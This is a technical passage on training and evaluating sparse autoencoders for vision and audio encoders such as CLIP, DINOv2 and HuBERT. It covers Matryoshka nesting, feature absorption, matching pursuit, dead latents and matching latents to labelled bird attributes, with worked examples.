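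Both penalties apply only to latents that the TopK rule selected for at least one input in the batch. Other latents get no reconstruction gradient, so a penalty would push them towards zero with nothing to counteract it. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction, the number of permanently inactive latents in one CLIP configuration rose from 40 to 2,514.

The off-support penalty was tested on CLIP, SigLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. It raised average monosemanticity in all 18 configurations and left explained variance almost unchanged. The gain depended heavily on the encoder. At $k = 32$ on ImageNet, the monosemanticity score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for the supervised transformer but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2. The penalty's strength was chosen to maximise this same score on validation data, which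 favours the penalised SAEs somewhat, although a broad range of strengths improved the score.

The ratio penalty had smaller effects on monosemanticity but made the choice of $k$ less critical. It reduced the loss in reconstruction quality when the SAE kept fewer latents than in training. With either penalty, keeping more latents than in training no longer worsened reconstruction. The penalties don't set a separate $k$ for each input, but they make a poor choice of $k$ less harmful.

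It is less clear that the off-support penalty would help an SAE recover labelled attributes. Jacquier and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, and it rose from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP at $k = 32$. But class purity and monosemanticity are both calculated only from the images on which a latent fires, so neither counts the images on which it should have fired and didn't. In the close-up, the eye ring is present, but the penalty pushes its latent further towards zero. A latent that responds only to the most obvious eye rings could have high class purity and still miss most of the birds with that label.

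## Choosing a nested dictionary: the Matryoshka designs

All of these sparsity rules leave an incentive for feature absorption, because absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent. A larger dictionary makes the problem worse because it has room for more specialised latents. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by changing the loss so that the SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its code each time.

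Two different designs are called Matryoshka SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests the dictionary, so that the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests the number of active latents, so that the SAE must reconstruct well from its few strongest latents and also from many. We can call the first design prefix nesting and the second k-nesting.

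The name comes from Matryoshka representation learning, a method that trains an embedding so that its first coordinates also work on their own. Prefix nesting follows that method more closely. In a December 2024 forum post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Bussmann and his coauthors noted that Noa Nabeshima had worked on the idea in parallel and chosen the same name. Zaigrajew and colleagues later wrote that Bussmann's team and Nabeshima had independently proposed the same design as theirs, but the losses differ. A reader who meets a "Matryoshka SAE" in a vision paper can tell which design it uses by checking whether the training details list several dictionary sizes or several values of $k$.

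### Prefix nesting

Let $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_G = n$ be a series of dictionary sizes that ends with the full dictionary. The reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the loss, are

$$\hat{x}_{(m)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \big\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(m_g)} \big\rVert_2^2,$$

plus the usual auxiliary loss for latents that never fire. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

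In one training update, the SAE encodes a batch of activations and applies its sparsity rule once, to the whole code. It then builds the reconstruction in stages, starting from the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. It adds the contribution of latents 1 to 2,048 and records the error, then adds latents 2,049 to 6,144 and records the error again, and so on up to 65,536. The gradient of the summed errors updates all the weights together. A latent affects only the errors recorded after it is added, so the first group affects all five and the last group affects only the final one.

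At test time the SAE uses the whole dictionary, with a fixed threshold in place of BatchTopK. One can also keep only the first $m_g$ latents and treat them as a smaller SAE. Bussmann and colleagues did this with a dictionary of 36,864 latents, of which 32 were active on average. About 22 of those 32 were among the first 2,304 latents, which make up about 6% of the dictionary.

### k-nesting

Zaigrajew and colleagues leave the dictionary undivided and vary $k$:

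$$z^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_k(\pi)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \big\lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}\, z^{(k_j)} + b_{\text{dec}}) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the vector of pre-activations. The values of $k$ are powers of 2 up to the dictionary size, which makes about a dozen for a dictionary of 6,144 latents, one of the sizes they trained on CLIP. The weights $\alpha_j$ are either all 1 or decrease from $h$ to 1 as $k$ grows, which puts more emphasis on the sparse reconstructions. The loss extends the idea of Multi-TopK from two values of $k$ to the whole range.

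In each update, the SAE computes the pre-activations once and makes a separate TopK selection for each $k$. It decodes each selection and adds up the weighted errors. The selections are nested because an input's two strongest latents are always among its four strongest. But the selected latents vary by input, so no latent has a fixed place in the order.

After training, the user can apply TopK with any $k$ or keep only the ReLU. With the ReLU alone, the code is much less sparse than in most SAEs. This is easy to miss because Zaigrajew and colleagues use "$L_0$" for the share of latents that are zero rather than the number that are active. They report 0.829 for the 6,144-latent SAE with decreasing weights, which implies about 1,050 active latents for a 768-dimensional activation. The average latent would be active on about 17% of images, far too often for a rare attribute such as a particular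 bill shape. These estimates are rough, since the same table gives 0.95 for a TopK SAE with $k = 64$, where the arithmetic would give 0.99. For matching latents to attributes, it seems better to apply TopK and report the $k$.

### One photograph under both losses

Suppose a photograph of a sparrow activates four latents, in dictionary order: "bird" at 1.0, "water" at 0.2, "sparrow markings" at 2.0 and "branch" at 0.6. Suppose also that their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values left out. The prefix-nested SAE has prefixes of 2 and 4 latents and a sparsity rule that keeps the three largest values. The k-nested SAE uses $k = 1$, 2 and 4.

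| Loss term | Latents in the reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 2 | bird | 4.40 |
| Prefix of 4 | bird, sparrow markings, branch | 0.04 |
| $k = 1$ | sparrow markings | 1.40 |
| $k = 2$ | sparrow markings, bird | 0.40 |
| $k = 4$ | all four | 0 |

The prefix loss is 4.44 and the k-nested loss, with equal weights, is 1.80. These totals aren't comparable, but it is useful to compare which latents enter each term. The prefix of 2 includes the "bird" latent but excludes "sparrow markings", even though "sparrow markings" is twice as strong. The remaining error shifts the "bird" direction slightly towards sparrow markings and branches. Other photographs shift it towards gulls or water, so it comes to represent mostly what birds have in common.

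With k-nesting, "sparrow markings" comes first because it is the strongest latent for this photograph. For a photograph of a gull, another latent would. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that low values of $k$ capture coarse, high-level concepts, but the loss only requires the strongest latents to explain as much of the activation as possible, which a very specific latent can also do.

### Why prefix nesting should reduce absorption

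The argument needs only two latents. Let $b$ be the direction for "bird" and $s$ the direction for whatever distinguishes sparrows from other birds, again perpendicular and of length 1. A sparrow's activation is $b + s$ and any other bird's is $b$. The SAE could learn either of two dictionaries:

- Separate latents: latent 1 has direction $b$ and fires on all birds, and latent 2 has direction $s$ and fires on sparrows.
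- Absorption: latent 1 has direction $b$ but stays off for sparrows, and latent 2 has the combined direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$.

Both reconstruct every photograph perfectly, but absorption has the lower L1 penalty for a sparrow, 1.41 instead of 2, so training an ordinary SAE favors it.

We now add a prefix that contains only latent 1. With separate latents, this prefix reconstructs a sparrow as $b$ and misses $s$, for an error of 1. With absorption, latent 1 is off and the prefix misses both $b$ and $s$, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by only $0.59\lambda$ (ignoring shrinkage), so separate latents give a lower total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

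k-nesting gives the opposite result in the same example. With $k = 1$, the separate latents can supply only $b$ or $s$ for a sparrow, for an error of 1, while the absorbed "sparrow" latent supplies both and has no error. With $k = 2$ there is no error either way. The low-$k$ term thus rewards absorption. Two latents are a long way from a dictionary for CLIP, and the terms with large $k$ put little pressure on sparsity, so it would be wrong to conclude that k-nested SAEs must absorb more. But evidence that prefix nesting reduces absorption shouldn't be credited to k-nesting. Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves mention absorption as one possible reason why their decoder directions are not quite perpendicular. Their test for hierarchy adds latents in order of size and finds that reconstruction keeps improving, whereas a TopK SAE levels off soon after its training $k$. This shows that one can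 cut the code at many lengths, which is useful, but not that the strongest latents are the more general ones.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the argument for prefix nesting on artificial data with a known tree of features. An ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off whenever a child feature was present, while the nested SAE's parent latents stayed on. A similar pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-names latent that still fired on "Lily". On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the nested SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK.

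Absorption there means failures to detect a word's first letter, so these results are about text. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of input, but it has a limit that matters for labelled attributes. A prefix protects "bird" from "sparrow" only if it contains "bird" and not "sparrow". If both are in the same group, such as the first 2,048 latents, every loss term includes either both or neither, and absorption still saves a latent. Early places also go to the latents that reduce the error most over the whole dataset, which may not be the ones people would call general. On a varied image collection, "blue sky" is much more likely to get an early place than "striped breast", so a striped-breast latent could end up in the same group as the species latents that absorb it.

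Sampling new prefix sizes for each batch would eventually put a prefix boundary between nearly every pair of latents. Bussmann and colleagues used random prefixes on the artificial data, but on Gemma-2-2B they found them no better than fixed ones and slightly worse on some measures.

### What nesting costs

Early latents are trained on several losses with slightly different optima. Suppose one bird photograph in ten shows a sparrow. If the "bird" latent must reconstruct all the bird photographs on its own, its best direction leans about 6° from $b$ towards $s$. In the full dictionary, the "sparrow" latent can supply the rest, so the best direction for "bird" is $b$ itself, and training has to compromise between the two.

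Such a compromise might explain a result in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which compares SAEs on an artificial tree of 20 concepts. The prefix-nested SAE avoided absorption, but its latents for sibling concepts pointed partly away from each other, although the true directions did not. If the "bird" latent leans towards the average of all species, the "sparrow" latent has to subtract the part that comes from gulls and finches. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the relations between siblings but merged children with their parents.

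A nested SAE can also reconstruct less well at equal L0. On Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues expected a gap of this kind, because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with fewer latents and the nested loss discourages absorption. This is a reason not to rank a nested SAE below an ordinary one on explained variance alone.

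The trade-off depends on how strongly the loss enforces the nesting. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each error by the number of latents its group adds, the language model performed as well on the reconstructed activations as it did with BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the latents harder to interpret. Blocking the gradient between groups, so that later losses could not influence earlier latents, lowered absorption at small L0 but hurt sparse probing, so that influence seems partly useful.

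Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. k-nesting needs a separate decoder pass for each value of $k$, also only during training.

On a chess-playing model whose activations have 512 numbers, prefix-nested SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 but somewhat worse at an L0 above 150. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because so many active latents is a lot relative to the width of the activation. CLIP's image embeddings have 512 or 768 numbers, so a nested SAE trained on them with a high L0 could have the same problem.

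Nesting also does not make the dictionary reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the loss does not guarantee the same useful features in a second training run or at another sparsity level.

### Nesting and the sparsity rule are separate choices

Prefix nesting determines which latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, but a Matryoshka SAE still needs a sparsity rule to choose which latents are active for each input. Bussmann and colleagues used a ReLU with an L1 penalty on their artificial data and BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B. With only one group, the BatchTopK version is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

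In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) treat nesting and the sparsity rule as separate choices. They trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on patch activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and gave all of them the same prefix loss with ten prefixes. At $k = 32$, TopK and BatchTopK both left 0.26 of the variance unexplained. Because every SAE was nested, differences between them reflect the sparsity rule. The study has no SAE without nesting, so it can't show what the nesting contributed.

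Settings don't always carry over between studies, even with the same rule. Zhang and colleagues average the prefix errors and add the L1 penalty once, whereas Bussmann and colleagues summed the errors and added a penalty for every prefix in their experiments on artificial data. The same $\lambda$ therefore has a different effect in each study.

A Matryoshka SAE can use BatchTopK as its sparsity rule, but published comparisons often list "Matryoshka" beside "TopK" as if the two were alternatives. Klotz and colleagues, for example, introduce it in a list with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. If a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK outscores a TopK SAE, the gain could come from the nesting, the batch-level budget or both. To isolate the nesting, one would train the same SAE with a single group and keep the sparsity rule, dictionary size and L0 the same. The effect of k-nesting is harder to isolate because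 k-nesting consists of TopK selections, so it changes the sparsity rule as well as the loss. Its nearest control is a TopK SAE scored with the same $k$ at test time.

### Matching pursuit

Another way to handle hierarchical concepts is to change how the SAE selects its latents. The designs so far compute all pre-activations at once from the same activation. A matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) instead picks latents one at a time, using an algorithm from the 1990s. As *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, the SAE starts with a residual equal to the activation minus the offset. At each step, it selects the dictionary direction that has the largest dot product with the residual, then subtracts that direction's contribution to get the residual for the next step. It stops after a fixed number of steps.

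For the activation $(1, 0.3)$ and the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, the dot products are 1.0, 0.98 and 0.3. Selecting the two largest at once would give $d_1$ and $d_2$, which largely repeat each other. Matching pursuit selects $d_1$ and subtracts it, leaving $(0, 0.3)$. The dot products are now 0, 0.18 and 0.3, so it selects $d_3$ and reconstructs the activation exactly.

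After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected. This suits a hierarchy in which the direction for "sparrow" is perpendicular to the direction for "bird", because subtracting the "bird" component leaves the "sparrow" component unchanged. On the artificial tree, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar. It also reports better reconstruction than the other SAEs at equal sparsity on CLIP, DINOv2 and two other vision models. Users can change the number of steps after training, and an extra step never increases the reconstruction error.

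The selection is greedy, however, so an early mistake affects every later step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the design as a way to study hierarchical concepts, not as a generally superior SAE. The design is also slower, because each active latent requires another pass over the dictionary. It also complicates matching latents to labels, because whether a "striped breast" latent fires depends on what the SAE has already subtracted. If the SAE first selects a latent for a striped species, little of the stripe information may remain in the residual, so the "striped breast" latent may not fire, which would look much like absorption.

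There is little evidence from audio. Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, trained SAEs on music embeddings from two audio models. They mention in a footnote that TopK and matching pursuit gave similar results overall to BatchTopK, which they used for the rest of the study.

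## Collecting activations and training the autoencoder

An SAE of any design needs many activations to train on. Researchers run the pretrained encoder over a collection of images or recordings, save the vectors from one layer, and train the SAE on those vectors alone.

### What counts as one example

A vision transformer produces one vector for each image patch and usually one more, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patch vectors and a class token. An SAE can learn from patch vectors or class tokens, but the choice should fit the labels. A label such as "striped breast" describes a whole photograph, so it can be compared directly with the class token's single code. Klotz and colleagues use the class token for this kind of comparison. Patch codes show where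 in the image a latent fires, but most patches of a bird photograph contain leaves, sky or some other part of the bird, so the 256 codes have to be combined before they are compared with the label.

The SAE should also be trained on the kind of vector it will later encode. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained most of their CLIP SAEs on class tokens. They trained separate SAEs on two randomly chosen tokens per image for an experiment in changing what LLaVA writes about an image. LLaVA is a language model that takes CLIP's token vectors as input.

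The mismatch with labels is worse in audio. Whisper and HuBERT produce 50 frames per second, so a ten-second clip gives 500 activations. If the clip is labeled "laughter" but the laugh lasts half a second, only 25 frames contain it, and the label doesn't show which ones. Copying the label to every frame mislabels the other 475, so a latent that detects laughter perfectly appears to miss 95% of the laughter.

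Some attributes can have a label for each frame. Aparin and colleagues use a forced aligner, a program that lines up a transcript with its recording, to find which speech sound each frame contains. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) calculate pitch, loudness and timbre at each moment directly from the audio. For laughter, a person would have to mark where each laugh starts and ends. Otherwise the frames have to be pooled into one vector per clip.

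### Pooling before or after the SAE

With mean pooling, the SAE trains on the average of the activations from all the frames in a recording. In the example, laughter would contribute only 5% of its usual strength to that average, and a TopK rule could easily drop it. Mean pooling is better suited to attributes that last for the whole recording, such as a speaker's accent. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, study models that compress speech and rebuild it. Their earlier work on accents used mean-pooled utterances, but here they train on single frames, which lets them edit the codes and turn them back into speech.

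The alternative is to encode every frame and pool the codes. The table shows three invented latents over the same 500 frames.

| What the latent does | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at 2.0 for 25 frames (a short laugh) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Fires at 0.1 in every frame (a faint hum) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fires at 2.0 in one frame (an error) | 2.0 | 0.004 |

Mean pooling gives the laugh and the hum the same value. Max pooling separates them but doesn't distinguish the laugh from a single mistaken frame. But if a matching score depends only on whether the pooled value is above zero, the two methods give identical results. Activations are never negative, so both the mean and the maximum are above zero whenever the latent fires in at least one frame.

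Neither method keeps the code sparse. In the SAEs that Aparin and colleagues trained, an average of 50 of the 6,144 latents (0.8%) are active per frame. If frames were independent, the average latent would have a 98% chance of firing at least once in 500 frames. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real figure is lower, but even 50 independent frames would activate about a third of the latents. Aparin and colleagues found latents that fire in every recording they tested, although few fire in more than half of all frames. It therefore makes sense to set a threshold above zero for pooled codes and to report L0 per clip as well as per frame. The same applies to image patches.

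### Layer and normalisation

An SAE can only recover what the chosen layer contains. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained an SAE on the class token at every layer of DINOv2 and concluded that the early layers' class tokens contain no information. This is plausible because the class token starts the same for every image and picks up content only as it passes through the layers. An SAE trained on an early layer's class token could have a very low loss because there is hardly anything to reconstruct.

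An earlier layer may be a better choice than the last. Gao and colleagues took activations from three quarters or five sixths of the way through their language models, to get many features before the network specialises in predicting the next word. Pach and colleagues compared several layers from the middle to the end of CLIP, and Aparin and colleagues trained on all 12 layers of each audio model. Klotz and colleagues used only the final layer, so their comparison can't show whether a fine texture is easier to read from the middle of DINOv2.

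Layers also differ in the scale of their activations, which changes the balance between the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty in the loss. If every activation doubles in length, the squared error of an equally good reconstruction quadruples, but an L1 penalty only doubles and a penalty on the number of active latents stays the same, so the same $\lambda$ gives a denser code.

Dividing all activations by one constant solves this and preserves the differences in length between inputs. Aparin and colleagues instead scale each activation to length 1, which removes those differences too. This keeps a few very long activations from dominating training. Without it, an activation ten times as long as the others can contribute a hundred times as much squared error. But it also discards any information in the length. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ both become $(0.6, 0.8)$. Gao and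 colleagues also subtract the average of an activation's own coordinates before scaling it. The activations used for evaluation need the same preprocessing as the training activations.

Paek and colleagues normalise the code as well, rescaling each input's latents to a common overall size. They found that this prevented artefacts when they edited latents. The rescaling doesn't change which latents are active, but it makes each latent's value depend on the others.

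### How much data, how many latents

An SAE learns a latent for a concept only if enough of its training examples contain the concept. CUB's training split has 5,994 photographs. With 32 active latents per photograph and a dictionary of 4,096, the average latent is active on about 47 photographs. Klotz and colleagues found that none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed that trait, which they explain by its rarity.

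Aparin and colleagues had far more data, training each SAE on 500 million frames (about 2,800 hours of audio), so the average latent was active on about 4 million frames. They gave extra weight to small collections of emotional speech and sound effects, and the final mixture was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Without this weighting, a very large collection of audiobooks would have dominated, and learning a latent for sneezing would have done little to reduce the training loss. They also shuffled frames from many recordings into each batch, so that a batch didn't consist of nearly identical neighbouring frames.

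Larger dictionaries need more training. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for the loss to level off grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. The same exponent may not hold for images, but if it did, going from 128 to 4,096 latents would require eight times as many examples. A fixed number of passes over the data may therefore suit some dictionary sizes better than others.

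The average latent fires on a fraction of inputs equal to L0 divided by the number of latents. With $k = 32$, that is 25% of images for a dictionary of 128 latents, which is far too often for a rare attribute, and 0.8% for a dictionary of 4,096.

It is common either to fix the number of latents and $k$ for all encoders or to scale them with the activation width. Wang, Feng and colleagues use ten latents per coordinate and set $k$ to a tenth of the width. An activation of 128 numbers gets 1,280 latents and $k = 13$, while one of 1,024 gets 10,240 latents and $k = 103$. In both cases the average latent fires on about 1% of frames. Klotz and colleagues instead fix $k$ at 32, the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph. This is a reasonable starting point, although the SAE also needs latents for the background and anything else that nobody labelled.

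A $k$ close to the activation width makes the sparsity constraint ineffective, because the SAE can learn the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most and use them for nearly every input. Gao and colleagues saw such dense solutions begin at around $k = 256$ for 768-dimensional activations.

### The optimiser and dead latents

Nearly all of these studies use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. SAE gradients can be so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates and the steps shrink, so Gao and colleagues lowered it to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, a value several later studies copied. Gao and colleagues also found that the highest workable learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. Pach and colleagues follow this rule,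 so their largest dictionaries, at 64 times the activation width, use one eighth of the learning rate of their smallest.

Dead latents are a more serious problem. They have stopped firing on any input, and in a TopK SAE they get no reconstruction gradient that could revive them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in one large SAE trained without countermeasures.

They use two remedies. The SAE starts with each latent's encoding weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. During training, an auxiliary loss called AuxK makes dead latents reconstruct whatever the live ones missed:

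$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z^{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error. The code $z^{\text{dead}}$ keeps the $k_{\text{aux}}$ largest pre-activations among the dead latents and is zero everywhere else. Typical values are about half the activation width for $k_{\text{aux}}$ and $1/32$ for $\alpha$.

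Suppose no live latent represents white eye rings. The reconstruction of every bird with a white eye ring then misses the same direction, so that direction remains in $e$. The auxiliary loss turns some dead latents towards it and raises their pre-activations on those birds. Once a latent's pre-activation is among the $k$ largest for some photograph, the ordinary loss trains it instead. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead, and AuxK added about 10% to the computation.

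AuxK needs a rule for when a latent counts as dead, and Gao and colleagues usually count one as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. That threshold is too high for small image datasets. Fifty passes over CUB's training split amount to about 300,000 examples, and 50 passes over COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, amount to fewer than 6 million. No latent could be declared dead in either case, so AuxK would never take effect. Klotz and colleagues report following Gao and colleagues' hyperparameters. If those included this threshold, their auxiliary loss had no effect.

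### Two published recipes

| | Klotz and colleagues | Aparin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoders | CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Whisper-small, HuBERT-base |
| One example | Class token, final layer | One frame, each of 12 layers |
| Activation width | 1,024 (CLIP), 384 (DINOv2) | 768 |
| Training data | CUB or COCO, 50 passes | About 2,800 hours, 200,000 steps of 2,500 frames |
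| Designs | TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
| Dictionary size | 128 to 4,096 | 6,144 |
| $k$ | 32 (JumpReLU uses a penalty) | 50 |
| Dead latents | AuxK | No auxiliary loss |
| Adam learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0002, falling to zero over the last fifth |
| Stopping | Early, by validation loss | After a fixed number of steps |

Based on the standard models' activation widths, some of the vision dictionaries are smaller than the activations they encode. The vision study uses dictionary sizes of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. For CLIP, the first three are smaller than the activation and 1,024 is equal to it. (The first three would also be smaller than the 768-number projection of the class token that CLIP compares with text.) For DINOv2, 128 and 256 are smaller. A dictionary of 128 directions can reconstruct at most a 128-dimensional part of a 1,024-dimensional space,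 so these SAEs have to discard some of the activation, however many latents are active.

Because the encoders differ in width, the same dictionary size gives them different expansion factors. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has an expansion factor of 4 for CLIP and nearly 11 for DINOv2. This could account for part of any difference between the two encoders at the same dictionary size.

Klotz and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the selected latents to their TopK and BatchTopK losses, which can bring back the shrinkage that these designs normally avoid.

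Aparin and colleagues chose their settings after trying expansion factors of 8 and 32 and values of $k$ from 25 to 200. Reconstruction was similar for the two expansion factors, though the smaller one was slightly better for HuBERT when few latents were active.

### Checks before using any labels

Several measurements can show that training has failed before anyone inspects an attribute. These don't include scores meant to measure interpretability without labels, which have their own problems.

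**Explained variance** compares the SAE with the simplest possible reconstruction, which returns the average activation $\bar{x}$ for every input:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Pach and colleagues call this $R^2$, and Gao and colleagues report the fraction on its own as a normalised error. $R^2$ is easier to compare between layers than the raw loss, though a high value means little if $k$ is also high.

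**L0 at test time** should be measured with the same selection rule used for the matching, and studies use different rules even for the same design. In their stability tests, Aparin and colleagues apply BatchTopK to one recording at a time instead of using a fixed threshold. They keep the $50n$ largest values across the recording's $n$ frames, so L0 always averages 50 per frame, but a quiet frame's code depends on how loud or complex the rest of the recording is.

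**The share of dead latents** shows how much of the dictionary is in use. Aparin and colleagues report that the number of live latents was always at least twice the activation width. For a dictionary of 6,144 latents, that guarantees only 1,536 live ones, or a quarter, although the actual number may be much higher. They dropped EnCodec, an audio compression model, because its SAE had only about as many live latents as the activation had coordinates. A latent that never activates on the labelled dataset isn't necessarily dead. For example, if the labelled dataset contains only bird photographs, an SAE trained on varied images will have latents for trains and keyboards that don't activate on it.

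**Held-out loss** is the reconstruction error on inputs that the SAE didn't train on. Klotz and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew, this loss fell steadily on COCO but rose on CUB for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They interpret the rise as overfitting, which is plausible because an SAE with 4,096 latents on CLIP has about 8.4 million weights, while the activations of CUB's training photographs contain only 6.1 million numbers. Some latents could memorise small groups of photographs.

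The test-time threshold could also explain the rise in loss. Both designs whose loss rose use a batch-level budget, which a fixed threshold normally replaces at test time. If that threshold lets through too few or too many latents on new photographs, the loss rises even without memorisation. TopK doesn't have this problem. Measuring L0 and comparing the loss on training and test photographs under the same threshold would help show whether the threshold or memorisation is responsible.

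### Why random seeds disagree

The last check is to train the SAE again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and usually the order of the data. If a "striped breast" latent appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to treat as a discovery about CLIP.

Two runs can be compared by their latents' on/off patterns. Aparin and colleagues measure the overlap between two latents as the number of frames on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They count a latent as recovered if its overlap with some latent in the other run exceeds 0.5. In HuBERT, the recovered share ranged from 7% to 70% depending on the layer. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a share $p$ of inputs have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$. This is tiny for rare latents but reaches 0.5 when $p$ is two thirds, so latents that fire on most inputs can count as recovered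 by chance. This is especially likely with pooled codes because they have many active latents.

Different seeds produce different dictionaries because many dictionaries can have nearly the same loss. For example, suppose the activations represent colour as a circle of equally common hues, and the SAE has six latents for it, one active at a time. The best arrangement spaces the latents evenly, so that each covers 60°. Rotating all six by 30° gives exactly the same loss, so one run might have a latent centred on red and another run a latent centred on orange. These latents would overlap on 30° of a combined 90°, or one third, and the test would count neither as recovered. Both dictionaries describe the hues equally well, but they could get quite different scores for the attribute "red".

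Small changes to the data have a similar effect. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models. It reports that minor changes to the dataset can substantially alter an SAE's dictionary, whereas older dictionary-learning methods are more stable but reconstruct less well. The proposed remedy is to stop the SAE from placing its directions anywhere it likes. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations $a_j$:

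$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ instead of the directions. The rest of the SAE can stay the same, including its TopK or JumpReLU sparsity rule. Fel and colleagues report that this makes the dictionary more stable.

The constraint also excludes some directions that one might want. Suppose an image without a bird has the activation 0, an image of an ordinary bird has $b$, and an image of a sparrow has $b + s$, where $s$ is whatever distinguishes sparrows. No weighted average of these three points is a nonzero multiple of $s$ alone, so the SAE can't learn a separate latent for sparrow markings. Subtracting the mean activation first would make the direction available again. Even with the constraint, two runs could disagree about where red ends and orange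 begins in the hue example, because the rotated directions all lie within the data.

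## Matching latents to labelled attributes

Matching compares an SAE's latents directly with an attribute's labels, without training a classifier. You mark each latent as on or off for each labelled image, then look for the latent that agrees best with the labels. Because the labels only determine which latents to pick, a good score can't come from weights tuned across hundreds of latents, as it can with a probe.

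### One latent per attribute

Klotz and colleagues count a latent as on for an image whenever its value is above zero. An image is a true positive (TP) if the latent is on and the attribute is present, a false positive (FP) if the latent is on and the attribute is absent, and a false negative (FN) if the latent is off although the attribute is present. These counts give

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

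Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's images that have the attribute. Recall ($R$) is the share of the attribute's images on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The latent with the highest F1 is the attribute's match.

Suppose that 20 of 100 bird photographs have the label "striped breast", and that two latents respond to them as follows.

| Latent | Striped photographs | Plain photographs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
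|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A is the better match, although it misses half of the striped birds.

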